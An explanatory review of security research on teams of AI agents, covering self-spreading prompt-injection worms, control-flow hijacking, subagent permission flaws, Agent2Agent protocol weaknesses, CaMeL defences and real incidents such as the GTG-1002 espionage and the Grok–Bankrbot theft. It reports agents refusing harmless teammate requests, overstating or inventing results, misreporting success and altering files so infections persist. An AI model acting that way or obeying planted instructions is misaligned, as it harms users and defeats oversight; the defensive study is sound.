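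The worm could travel through a web link, a recommended add-on (a "skill") or a direct message. The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, and counted a success only if the agent saved the instructions, acted on them after a restart and then passed them on. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Add-ons worked best, at 82%. The infected agent could try each target up to three times, which helped, as the first attempt against Kimi succeeded 22% of the time.

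In a separate test, the worm could make up to five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops by add-on, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. Direct messages did worst because agents changed the message when they retyped it. After a few copies, a "coordinator directive" could become a "peer suggestion". These changes may not keep limiting the spread, since *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an automated way to write infections that survive summarising and work on several agent platforms.

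Zhang and colleagues also project that the worm could infect nearly all of a network of 40,000 agents, but did not observe this. They assume that every infected agent meets five others in each round and succeeds as often as it did in the laboratory. Real users might not let their agents talk to that many unfamiliar agents, or might notice the messages.

An infection may not need a visible message to spread. Moritz Weckbecker and colleagues studied this in *Thought Virus* (2026), which builds on the finding that apparently irrelevant text can shift a model's preferences. According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), harmless-looking conversations containing specially chosen fragments of text changed which animals the agents preferred, and infected agents could influence others without either agent detecting it. This change in preference wouldn't stop a team of agents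 from working, but a filter that searches for hostile instructions would find nothing to block.

### Evidence that spread can be contained

Papadopoulos and colleagues' own experiments are the best reason to doubt that such infections are hard to stop. The researchers studied ideas and goals that spread by open persuasion, and concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

In their first setting, six coding agents shared files and a list of tasks. One was instructed to spread an idea by private message, and the researchers counted a teammate as infected only if its final notes clearly promoted the idea. Concern for whales spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the instructed agent could contact only one teammate,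 ideas seldom spread beyond that teammate.

When harmful ideas did take hold, they damaged cooperation. In one case, a team of Gemini agents dropped its assigned work and altered files so that the idea would persist. Infected agents often discussed converting or isolating teammates that had not joined them. But seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, agents tried to run a command against the computer's network settings.

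The second setting was a chain of up to ten hops. At each hop, two agents met briefly, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. The infections included actions such as deleting a user's files or running an unknown program. An agent with the infection in its main instruction file passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for an agent with it in another file. At those rates, an infected agent would have to meet about two others to sustain the spread in the first case and six in the second. Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability does not reliably predict its resistance.

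A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to delete the infection from its own file. Giving agents a task also reduced spread, mainly because infected agents turned to the task and didn't pass the message on.

These results partly cover a deliberate attacker. The researchers had a language model rewrite the messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. The warning still worked when they repeated this search against warned agents. But they did not use advanced techniques for getting past a model's refusals. On a mock social network, messages that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread, while a message combined with a program that overwrote the agent's instruction file had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash. A capable attacker would probably combine persuasion with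 such a program.

Warnings also worked much less well against AgentWorm. The strongest version told agents never to change their own files on the instructions of a message, web page or add-on, and it reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two experiments mostly used different models, wording and routes of infection, so it is hard to tell why one warning worked better than the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that once the worm is in the same file as the warning, the model gives both equal authority.

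Changes outside the model were more reliable. Blocking the worm's commands stopped the damage, but the worm still spread, leaving agents infected without symptoms. Running each agent's tools in a sealed environment, which discards changes to files when the session ends, stopped the worm in every trial. However, it would also discard useful changes, and none of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could analyse enabled it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) likewise reports that four architectural defences cut the success rate of injection attacks on a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%.

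Lee and Tiwari also found that defences worked better in combination. Labelling messages that came from other agents reduced attack success by only 5%. Marking those messages with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but an attack adapted to the symbol succeeded 76% of the time. Using both stopped every attack Lee and Tiwari tried, but they wrote those attacks by hand, and an automated search might find one that gets through.

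### When a defence makes agents refuse each other

A defence can protect a team of agents from infection but make them worse at working together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. A manager agent received a legitimate research goal and shared out the work, and another agent ran the laboratory robot. After two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five agents, chosen at random, so the instruction had to spread from agent to agent. The attack succeeded if any agent told the robot to carry out a reaction that would cause an explosion.

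The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, planted a false memory of handling a malicious message well. The memory was about something unrelated to the attack, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents only refused, and an active version, in which they also warned their teammates.

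The researchers measured cooperation by giving agents harmless but unusual requests partway through their work and recording how often the agents complied. The table shows the averages across models and the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Defence | Explosion avoided, average | Harmless requests accepted, average | Explosion avoided, GPT-4o | Harmless requests accepted, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
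| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

Safety instructions gave this version of GPT-4o a perfect security score but also made it refuse most of its teammates' harmless requests. The vaccines improved security with almost no loss of cooperation. This may be because they showed agents an example of a malicious message, instead of giving a general warning that made them suspect anything unusual.

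The effects varied between models. Instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 less secure, reducing the share of explosions avoided from 86.1% to 72.2% with passive instructions and 66.7% with active ones. GPT-4o mini avoided an explosion half the time with or without the passive vaccine. Each of these security figures comes from 36 simulations, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the drop in cooperation is much too large to be explained that way.

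Teams most need their agents to accept odd requests when something goes wrong. If a transformer fails at night, the control room's orchestrator may ask the forecasting agent to drop its work and check another district. If the agent refuses, the joint task becomes harder, whether or not an attacker is present. An attacker might even provoke such refusals by sending obviously suspicious messages, since a warning alone made groups less likely to agree in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments.

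The vaccines show that the trade-off is not inevitable, but a test that measures only security would miss it. Papadopoulos and colleagues' main results, for example, don't include how often warned agents refused harmless requests. Peigné and colleagues' own measure is rough because they tested single replies, not whether the team finished its work. They also used simple attacks on models from 2024 or earlier.

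Cooperation can also be part of the defence. In one simulation with the active vaccine, the first agent fell for the malicious instruction and passed it on. Its teammates became suspicious and warned the others, and the attack went no further. Cutting communication in response to the threat would have blocked those warnings too.

### Recovery after the source is gone

Removing the first infected agent does little to stop the attack once other agents hold copies. In *Agent Smith*, agents could recover because their albums had limited room, so old images dropped out. Files don't expire this way. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the worm from its own settings.

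Cleaning individual agents may not end an infection, because infected agents can reinfect the clean ones. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, between 37% and 58% of agents stay infected even if operators clean half of the infected agents in every round.

Operators also have to find what the infection has already changed. Exact copies are easy to search for, but agents often reword what they pass on. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' longer chains, the original idea faded but agents kept passing something on, so a search for the idea would have missed later carriers. Summaries, plans and decisions based on an infected message may contain none of its words. Yang and colleagues point out that how a system stores information determines whether operators can trace such material to its source and then withdraw or repair it.

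Researchers have studied recovery less than spread, but they could measure it by adapting the resilience score that Li and colleagues used for trained teams. They would let an infection spread, remove the attacker's message and the first infected agent, and then measure how well the other agents do their ordinary work. Running the test again after restoring the shared files from a clean copy would show how much of the remaining damage came from those files.

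## Security tests of the software that connects agents

An infection spreads only if at least one model follows the text it reads, but an attacker can also bypass the models and attack the software that connects them. If that software delivers a false message under a trusted name, an agent can respond as its developers intended and still damage the team's work.

### What an intruder can reach

Suppose an intruder breaks into the grid company's network, and every model in the control room is sound. The table lists six possible targets.

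| Target | What the intruder could do | What the group loses | How cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and identities | Log in as the forecasting agent | Correct coordination | Teammates plan around an impostor's forecasts, or stop accepting the real agent's |
| Message channels | Read, delay or drop messages | Secrecy and availability | Agents wait for replies that never arrive, or act without them |
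| Orchestrator | Reassign or cancel subtasks | Correct coordination and availability | Workers finish jobs that no longer fit together |
| Shared memory | Record that a live power line is switched off | Correct coordination | Every agent that reads the entry plans from the same false fact |
| Tool permissions | Remove an agent's permissions, or extend them | Availability or correct coordination | The right agent cannot send the settings, or the wrong one can |
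| Monitoring | Silence alarms or raise false ones | Correct coordination and availability | Operators miss the attack, or shut down healthy agents |

An intruder who only reads a team's messages does not directly disrupt its work, but can learn which agent the others depend on most. A company may also withdraw its agents from a joint project after a leak.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases for a team of agents that responds to computer break-ins. One agent sorts alerts, another gathers logs, another makes repairs, and an oversight agent has to approve any drastic step. A false memory entry marking a machine as already isolated could make the team ignore real alarms about it. Impersonating the oversight agent would be especially dangerous, because its approval is the last check.

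Human approval has weaknesses too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that a team of five agents can turn one decision into five approval requests. An attacker can then time a dangerous request for a busy period, when people approve requests without reading them. The paper presents these as worked examples and does not test them in experiments.

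### Control-flow hijacking

A program's control flow is the order in which it carries out its steps. In a team of language-model agents, the orchestrator often decides this order as the work proceeds, based on the other agents' reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an attacker can redirect the control flow with a single web page or file, without breaking into any system.

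The attack begins when a user asks the team to read the page. The agent that reads it cannot run programs. The page contains what looks like an error report, with an instruction to run a certain file to see the content. The agent faithfully relays this to the orchestrator, whose job includes finding ways around errors, and the orchestrator asks another agent to run the file. That agent complies because this is a normal request from its own orchestrator, and the file starts the attacker's program on the user's computer.

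Computer scientists have called this problem the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. Someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has permission into doing it for them. Here, each agent passes on the attacker's request as if it came from a teammate, until the request reaches an agent with the permissions to carry it out.

Triedman and colleagues tested three software frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, though they tested Crew AI only with the OpenAI models. The attacks tried to make the systems run a program that would give an outsider remote control of the computer. The researchers ran each variant ten times. Averaged across models, attacks through a malicious web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Results for particular models ranged from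 2% to 100%. AutoGen agents that took turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator, were also vulnerable.

A model's refusal of a harmful request did not reliably predict its behaviour in a team. Teams built on GPT-4o never opened such a remote connection when a user directly asked them to, but the attack through the web page succeeded 58% to 90% of the time. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

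Triedman and colleagues regard this as a different kind of attack from prompt injection, because three older injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. But the hijack also relies on planted text, so the comparison may only show that planted instructions work better when disguised as an error report than when stated openly. The models date from 2024, so the rates are not estimates for current products. Running the agents in a sealed environment would protect the rest of the computer, but not the data inside that environment. Attempts to steal personal data from Crew AI teams succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs.

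Yang and colleagues describe a later form of the attack, CFH-Hard, in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. The system allows the input, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the last agent receives a valid request from the agent before it. A defence that checks each step separately could therefore approve all of them. It would have to trace where the request began and whose authority it carried to detect the violation.

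### Agents that create other agents

Some systems let an agent create subagents while it works. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied what an attacker can do after compromising one agent in such a system. They mainly tested OpenClaw, the program that AgentWorm infected. They kept most of its default settings but gave the agents access to command-line tools. They demonstrated four flaws.

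- **Inherited memory.** The researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user said "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When a user said "popcorn" to the joke-teller, it read out the file too. An attacker's instruction could pass down in the same way.
- **Excess permissions.** A subagent created for an unrelated task made a disguised program executable, ran it, and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw did nothing to stop it.
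- **Outdated information.** The main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe. A subagent then changed the file, but the record stayed the same. The same flaw means that deleting a planted instruction from the parent does not delete it from subagents that already exist.
- **Stopping a colleague.** A subagent that reported the price of bitcoin shut down another that was tracking it, simply because a user told it to. It had no authority over the other subagent.

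The last flaw threatens cooperation most directly, since a compromised subagent could shut down the one that checks the team's work. All four attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the software is the cause. Cai and colleagues demonstrate the attacks but don't report success rates, so the study doesn't show how reliable they are.

Two other programs, Hermes and Agent Zero, were less exposed. Their subagents start from a short description of their role instead of a copy of the parent's memory, and neither program has long-lived subagents that a user could tell to stop others. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower exposure mostly to missing features, not deliberate security design, so the protection could disappear as the programs gain features.

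The paper proposes a registry that fixes each subagent's permissions when its parent creates it. A parent could not grant a permission it lacks, and an agent could stop only its own subagents. Each subagent would inherit only the memories its role requires, and would check a log of later corrections before acting. The paper explains how each measure would block the corresponding attack, but the log works only if agents obey it or the software enforces the check.

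### Rules for agents with different owners

Agents from different companies need shared rules for finding each other and handing over tasks. Google released one such set, the Agent2Agent protocol, in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and login requirements. Another company's orchestrator reads the card to decide whether to use the agent.

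Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, examined whether the protocol would be safe if everyone obeyed it. They used language models to turn the written specification into a formal map with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for ways an attacker could defeat the protocol's security goals while following every rule, even with all optional safeguards switched on. The automated process accepted 15 distinct flaws, and the researchers confirmed 11 of them by hand.

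One flaw is that the protocol does not assign an owner to the label that links the messages in a conversation. Any logged-in client that learns the label can therefore add a task to someone else's conversation, receive an answer shaped by the conversation's history, and distort later answers.

Another flaw is that each agent can identify only whoever contacted it directly. Suppose the grid company's orchestrator gives a task to an outside forecasting agent, which an attacker controls, and the forecaster passes part of it to a weather service. The weather service requests a password. The request passes back along the chain with no record of its origin, so to the operator it appears to come from the company's own orchestrator. If the operator sends the password back through the same chain, the forecaster can keep a copy.

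Two of the flaws threaten only availability. Agents can delegate tasks in a circle until each is waiting for another, and the protocol sets no time limit on a paused task. An agent that exploits either flaw could stall the joint task without sending any false messages.

The protocol also has no way to check whether an agent has the skills advertised on its "agent card". *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to recommend its cryptocurrency agent above all others, which is closer to dishonest advertising than to sabotage. The low count is weak evidence about how common hostile agents are, because the reviewers judged only the text of the cards, not how the agents behaved,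 and the search could not reach cards in private registries.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether a language model could screen the cards. They inserted attacks into real cards, and the best model caught 97.0% of them while wrongly flagging 1.7% of the unaltered cards. On a separate set of invented malicious cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. Among the cards they had found online, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 suspicious or malicious ones, but also 45.7% of the benign ones. A team that relied on it would reject nearly half of the honest agents. Peigné and colleagues found a similar problem when safety instructions made agents refuse harmless requests.

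### What the main defences leave open

Signed identities would stop an outsider from posing as the forecasting agent, unless the outsider stole its key. But a signed message can still be false or unsafe. In the hijacking experiments, every message came from the agent it appeared to come from. The 11 flaws in the Agent2Agent protocol also remain when every card carries a valid signature.

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. If no agent in the control room could run programs, Triedman and colleagues' attack could not succeed. Abuadbba and colleagues recommend strictly separating tools that read information from tools that change something. But at least one agent has to send settings to the inverters, and an attacker can target that agent through the other agents.

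Systems can also label each piece of data with its source and keep the label attached as the data moves. The software can then block a sensitive action that depends on an outside web page. Yang and colleagues warn that this source information can disappear when an agent summarises, translates or delegates. An accurate label shows only the source, so data from a trusted meter would still pass if an intruder had tampered with the meter.

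CaMeL, a 2025 defence designed for single agents, uses two language models to separate trusted plans from untrusted data. One receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes the plan as a short program. The other processes the outside material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks which values came from outside. Instructions planted in the outside material can still change the wording of a summary, but they cannot add a step to the plan.

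### CaMeL in a team of agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protection holds when several agents each use it. The test system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

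The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary, with its planted request, in its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so it added a step to its plan and emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

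They also prove that the problem affects any team of two or more agents in which each agent has one superior. Suppose agent A uses a tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. If A has a subordinate, some request will make A include the data in an instruction to it. If A has only a superior, some request will make the superior collect the data from A and send it back in a new instruction. In both cases, untrusted data reaches a model that writes plans, so securing each agent separately is not enough to protect the team.

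A proposed defence, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data from tools. Instructions must not depend on the result of any tool, and the model that writes the receiving agent's plan cannot see data sent through the second channel.

The comparison used 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and 949 attack cases for each model and design. In the table, "separate" means each agent used CaMeL on its own, and "multi" means multi-CaMeL. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

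| Model | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | Separate | Multi | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Separate | Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

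On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents, about nine in 4,745 cases, all relied on boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about this weakness could target it, so 0.2% may understate the remaining risk.

The drop in completed tasks was much larger than the difference in security between the two forms of CaMeL. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed less than a third as many tasks as before. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points, although none of the attacks had worked against it even without multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition successfully attacked every model they targeted. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because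 they resembled a security test, which makes its results harder to interpret. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Results were better but still mixed on a second benchmark, which covers managing industrial equipment. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion from 87.5% to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, from 88.4% to 67.9% for Claude Fable 5 and from 81.2% to 48.2% for GPT-4.1. Stronger models tended to lose less, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

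Most of the failures happened because the agents had to commit to their plans before seeing any results. A CaMeL agent can only follow paths it planned for, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. Sometimes a subagent that could not find the data it needed returned data for a nearby machine or date, and the orchestrator used them without detecting the error. In the control room, the team might set one district's inverters using another district's forecast. A defence like this can make a team fail at its joint task, so it is worth using only where a successful attack would do more harm than the lost work.

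Multi-CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. Outside data can still determine which branch of a plan the team follows. If the plan is to shut down a transformer whenever a report describes it as failing, a false report will shut it down. The current software misses some indirect dependencies between values. The security argument does not yet cover teams that share memory or whose members contact each other freely.

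### Whether this is ordinary computer security

Much of this evidence suggests that agent teams have ordinary security problems. A reviewer would look for conversations without owners, tasks without time limits and programs with too many permissions in any networked software, and engineers know how to repair these flaws. Cai and colleagues' attacks worked with models from every vendor they tested. Even CaMeL adapts an older idea, control-flow integrity, which restricts a conventional program to paths that its designers allowed.

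Nguyen and colleagues reply that older security frameworks assume a fixed order of steps, clear trust boundaries, no memory between tasks and recognisable hostile inputs, and that none of these assumptions holds for teams of agents. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats, and the best, from the software-security organisation OWASP, reached 65.3% coverage. This figure is only a rough guide, because they drafted the threat list with generative AI before an expert reviewed it.

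Control-flow hijacking is stronger evidence for the reply. An access rule can allow the coding agent to run programs when the orchestrator asks, and the attack stays within that rule. To block it, the rule would have to consider why the orchestrator asked, and in free-form language an outsider's reason can look just like the user's. The old principles still apply, but software can enforce them only if agents keep instructions separate from data. The completion rates for multi-CaMeL show how much useful flexibility this separation can remove.

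### From the laboratory to live systems

In a penetration test, people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A laboratory test can show that a way in exists, but not how many live systems have it. Triedman and colleagues changed the frameworks' default settings as little as possible and attacked no live services. A company using the same software might have removed the agent that runs programs, or connected that agent to something more sensitive. A company's own code might also add an ownership check that the Agent2Agent specification lacks.

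Like the trojan experiments, these tests begin with the attacker's material already in place. They also rarely include the staff who might notice a strange login and disconnect the system. Yang and colleagues add that many tests keep the agents, their connections and their roles fixed, whereas live systems may create agents, reroute messages and change permissions during a task. A result can therefore be out of date soon after the test.

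Most of these tests also end once the attack has worked. Triedman and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agents were about to run the attacker's program, and ended the test there. Their results show how often an attacker could get in, but not whether the remaining agents could detect the intrusion, isolate the damaged part and finish the job.

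## Recorded attacks by states, companies and hackers

Few public records describe a real attack on a group of cooperating AI agents. In the clearest case, a theft in May 2026, someone used one agent to give an order to another. More often, attackers have used agents as tools, misled a single agent, or targeted the people and software around it.

| Case | Attacker | Role of a multi-agent system | Kind of attack |
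|---|---|---|---|
| False news report, April 2013 | Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's government | Close analogy (automated traders) | Cyber attack |
| GTG-1002 espionage, September 2025 | Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Tool | Cyber attack |
| Advertising planted in assistants' memory, reported February 2026 | 31 companies | None (the targets were single assistants) | Prompt injection |
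| Theft through Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | A user of the social network X | Target (two agents) | Prompt injection |
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | Unknown | None (the targets were people) | Cyber attack |
| Instruction file for coding agents, October 2026 | Unknown | None known (the target was one agent) | Prompt injection, to install malware |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, July 2026 | No outside attacker | The agents were the intruders | Cyber attack |

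None of these cases involved an adversarial example or a trojan in a model's parameters. Three relied on prompt injection, which doesn't clearly belong to any of the four kinds of attack.

### States: espionage with a team of agents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

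The hackers built an orchestrator that split each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave the jobs to Claude subagents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson uses the case to argue that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each member has. A subagent trained to refuse to help with cyber attacks may never see enough of the plan to recognise that its job is part of one.

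Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

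The attackers aimed to steal information, and Anthropic does not report any harm to the victims' own agents. But an attacker could use the same access to disrupt a team of agents. In one of the successful break-ins, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and identified its databases and workflow orchestration platforms, which schedule and connect automated jobs. It also collected passwords and worked out which services each one opened.

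*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) doesn't explain how Anthropic traced GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check the attribution. GTG-1002 is no longer the latest case. Malpedia's catalogue entry for the report lists 37 group labels under a later Anthropic report on misuse, from September 2026.

### An older analogy: the false report of 2013

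On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. According to Finextra's *AP Twitter hack sparks share sell off*, the Dow Jones index fell 145 points, or 0.9%, which took about $130 billion off the value of US stocks. An Associated Press reporter quickly said the message was false, and the market recovered within minutes.

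Automated trading programs probably made the fall faster but did not start it. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) cites Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex. The first high-frequency trading firms reacted about 15 seconds after the message, whereas most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds. Hunsader therefore thinks that people made the first trades and that programs designed to follow the market then joined in. He also says that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, faster than in the flash crash of 2010.

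These programs had different owners and no joint task, so this was not an attack on a cooperating team, but the harm spread in a similar way. The hackers broke into one trusted account and didn't touch any trading program, but many programs then made the same mistake together, partly because each was reacting to the others. The message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out, so checking the wire before selling could have exposed the lie.

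The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the hoax. In 2016, US prosecutors charged two men with conspiracy over the group's hacking, including this incident. The US Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges that the group acted in support of the Syrian government, which does not necessarily mean that it acted on the government's orders. A later indictment announced by the department names the Associated Press among the group's targets. Prosecutors also charged one of the two men with hacking online businesses and extorting money from them, so he is hard to classify as either a state attacker or a criminal.

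### Companies: advertising in an assistant's memory

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how some companies have tried to plant instructions in the memory of other people's AI assistants. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations about other things.

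Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts inserted whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory. A free software package called CiteMET provides ready-made code for the buttons, so companies need almost no skill to try this.

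Microsoft did not measure how many of the 50 prompts changed an assistant's recommendations. It found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in its own Copilot. Microsoft sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise the problem, but its report includes example prompts that other researchers could look for.

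These companies were promoting themselves, not disabling a competitor's agents or breaking up their cooperation. Microsoft does use the phrase "competitor sabotage", but for a hypothetical case in which an assistant keeps recommending one invoicing service over equally good alternatives. The rivals would lose sales, but no agent would fail. The one malicious agent card that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found online also promoted its owner's product, by telling other agents to recommend it.

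The same method could still affect a team of agents. Suppose the grid company has one agent that recommends suppliers and another that places orders. If text planted in the first agent's memory makes it favour one maker of inverters, the second will order from that maker without reading the text. The team would finish its task but spend the company's money badly, and checking whether the order went through would not reveal the problem.

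### Hackers: one agent giving orders to another

The theft of May 2026 involved Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on X, and Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, had created a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at Grok's developer, xAI, administered the wallet, and whoever controlled Grok's account on X controlled the money.

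The attacker didn't need to break into that account. They first sent a digital membership token that gave the wallet access to Bankrbot's transfer tools, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's public reply contained a plain instruction telling Bankrbot to send the wallet's tokens to someone else. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order and sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB.

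The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts the value at about $200,000, while BeInCrypto puts it at about $150,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives both figures as a range. Bankr said it had recovered about 80% of the funds. These accounts rely largely on posts on X and Bankr's statements, and the AI Incident Database describes most of the steps only as reported.

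Triedman and colleagues had demonstrated this "confused deputy" problem in the laboratory. Grok translated a message, an ordinary task for a chatbot, and Bankrbot obeyed the account that controlled the wallet. The attacker needed only public posts and a token, whereas many of the laboratory attacks assumed much more access.

The attacker profited because the two agents cooperated too readily. The theft did not destabilise them in the sense of stopping their cooperation. Requiring a person to approve large transfers would probably have prevented the loss, but it would also have removed much of the convenience of letting one agent instruct another.

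### Hackers: poisoned downloads and instruction files

Other hackers have put harmful code on sites where AI developers look for models and software. In May 2026, someone uploaded a fake OpenAI repository to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. It contained an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other private data. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it. The real number could be far lower, because the attackers inflated the download count to push the repository up the site's trending list. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* says that its position on the list helped make it look trustworthy.

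The repository carried ordinary malicious software, not a trojan learned by a model. So did a poisoned package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, which Tech Jack Solutions lists among the month's attacks on AI suppliers. The attackers published 84 versions in six minutes and stole credentials, and the incident affected OpenAI. Attacks like these target developers and their computers, but they could reach a team of agents indirectly if the attackers used a developer's stolen password to enter the systems on which the team runs.

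A more recent attack targeted a coding agent directly. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers explain how the agent should work in a particular folder. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the security company Forever Security had found a malicious version of this file in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a harmful npm package and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

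The company could not establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website delivered it through the browser. It reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both products can delegate work to subagents, so the planted instructions might have spread to other agents, but TechRadar mentions only one agent on the customer's machine. One security company is the only source for the report of a real attack.

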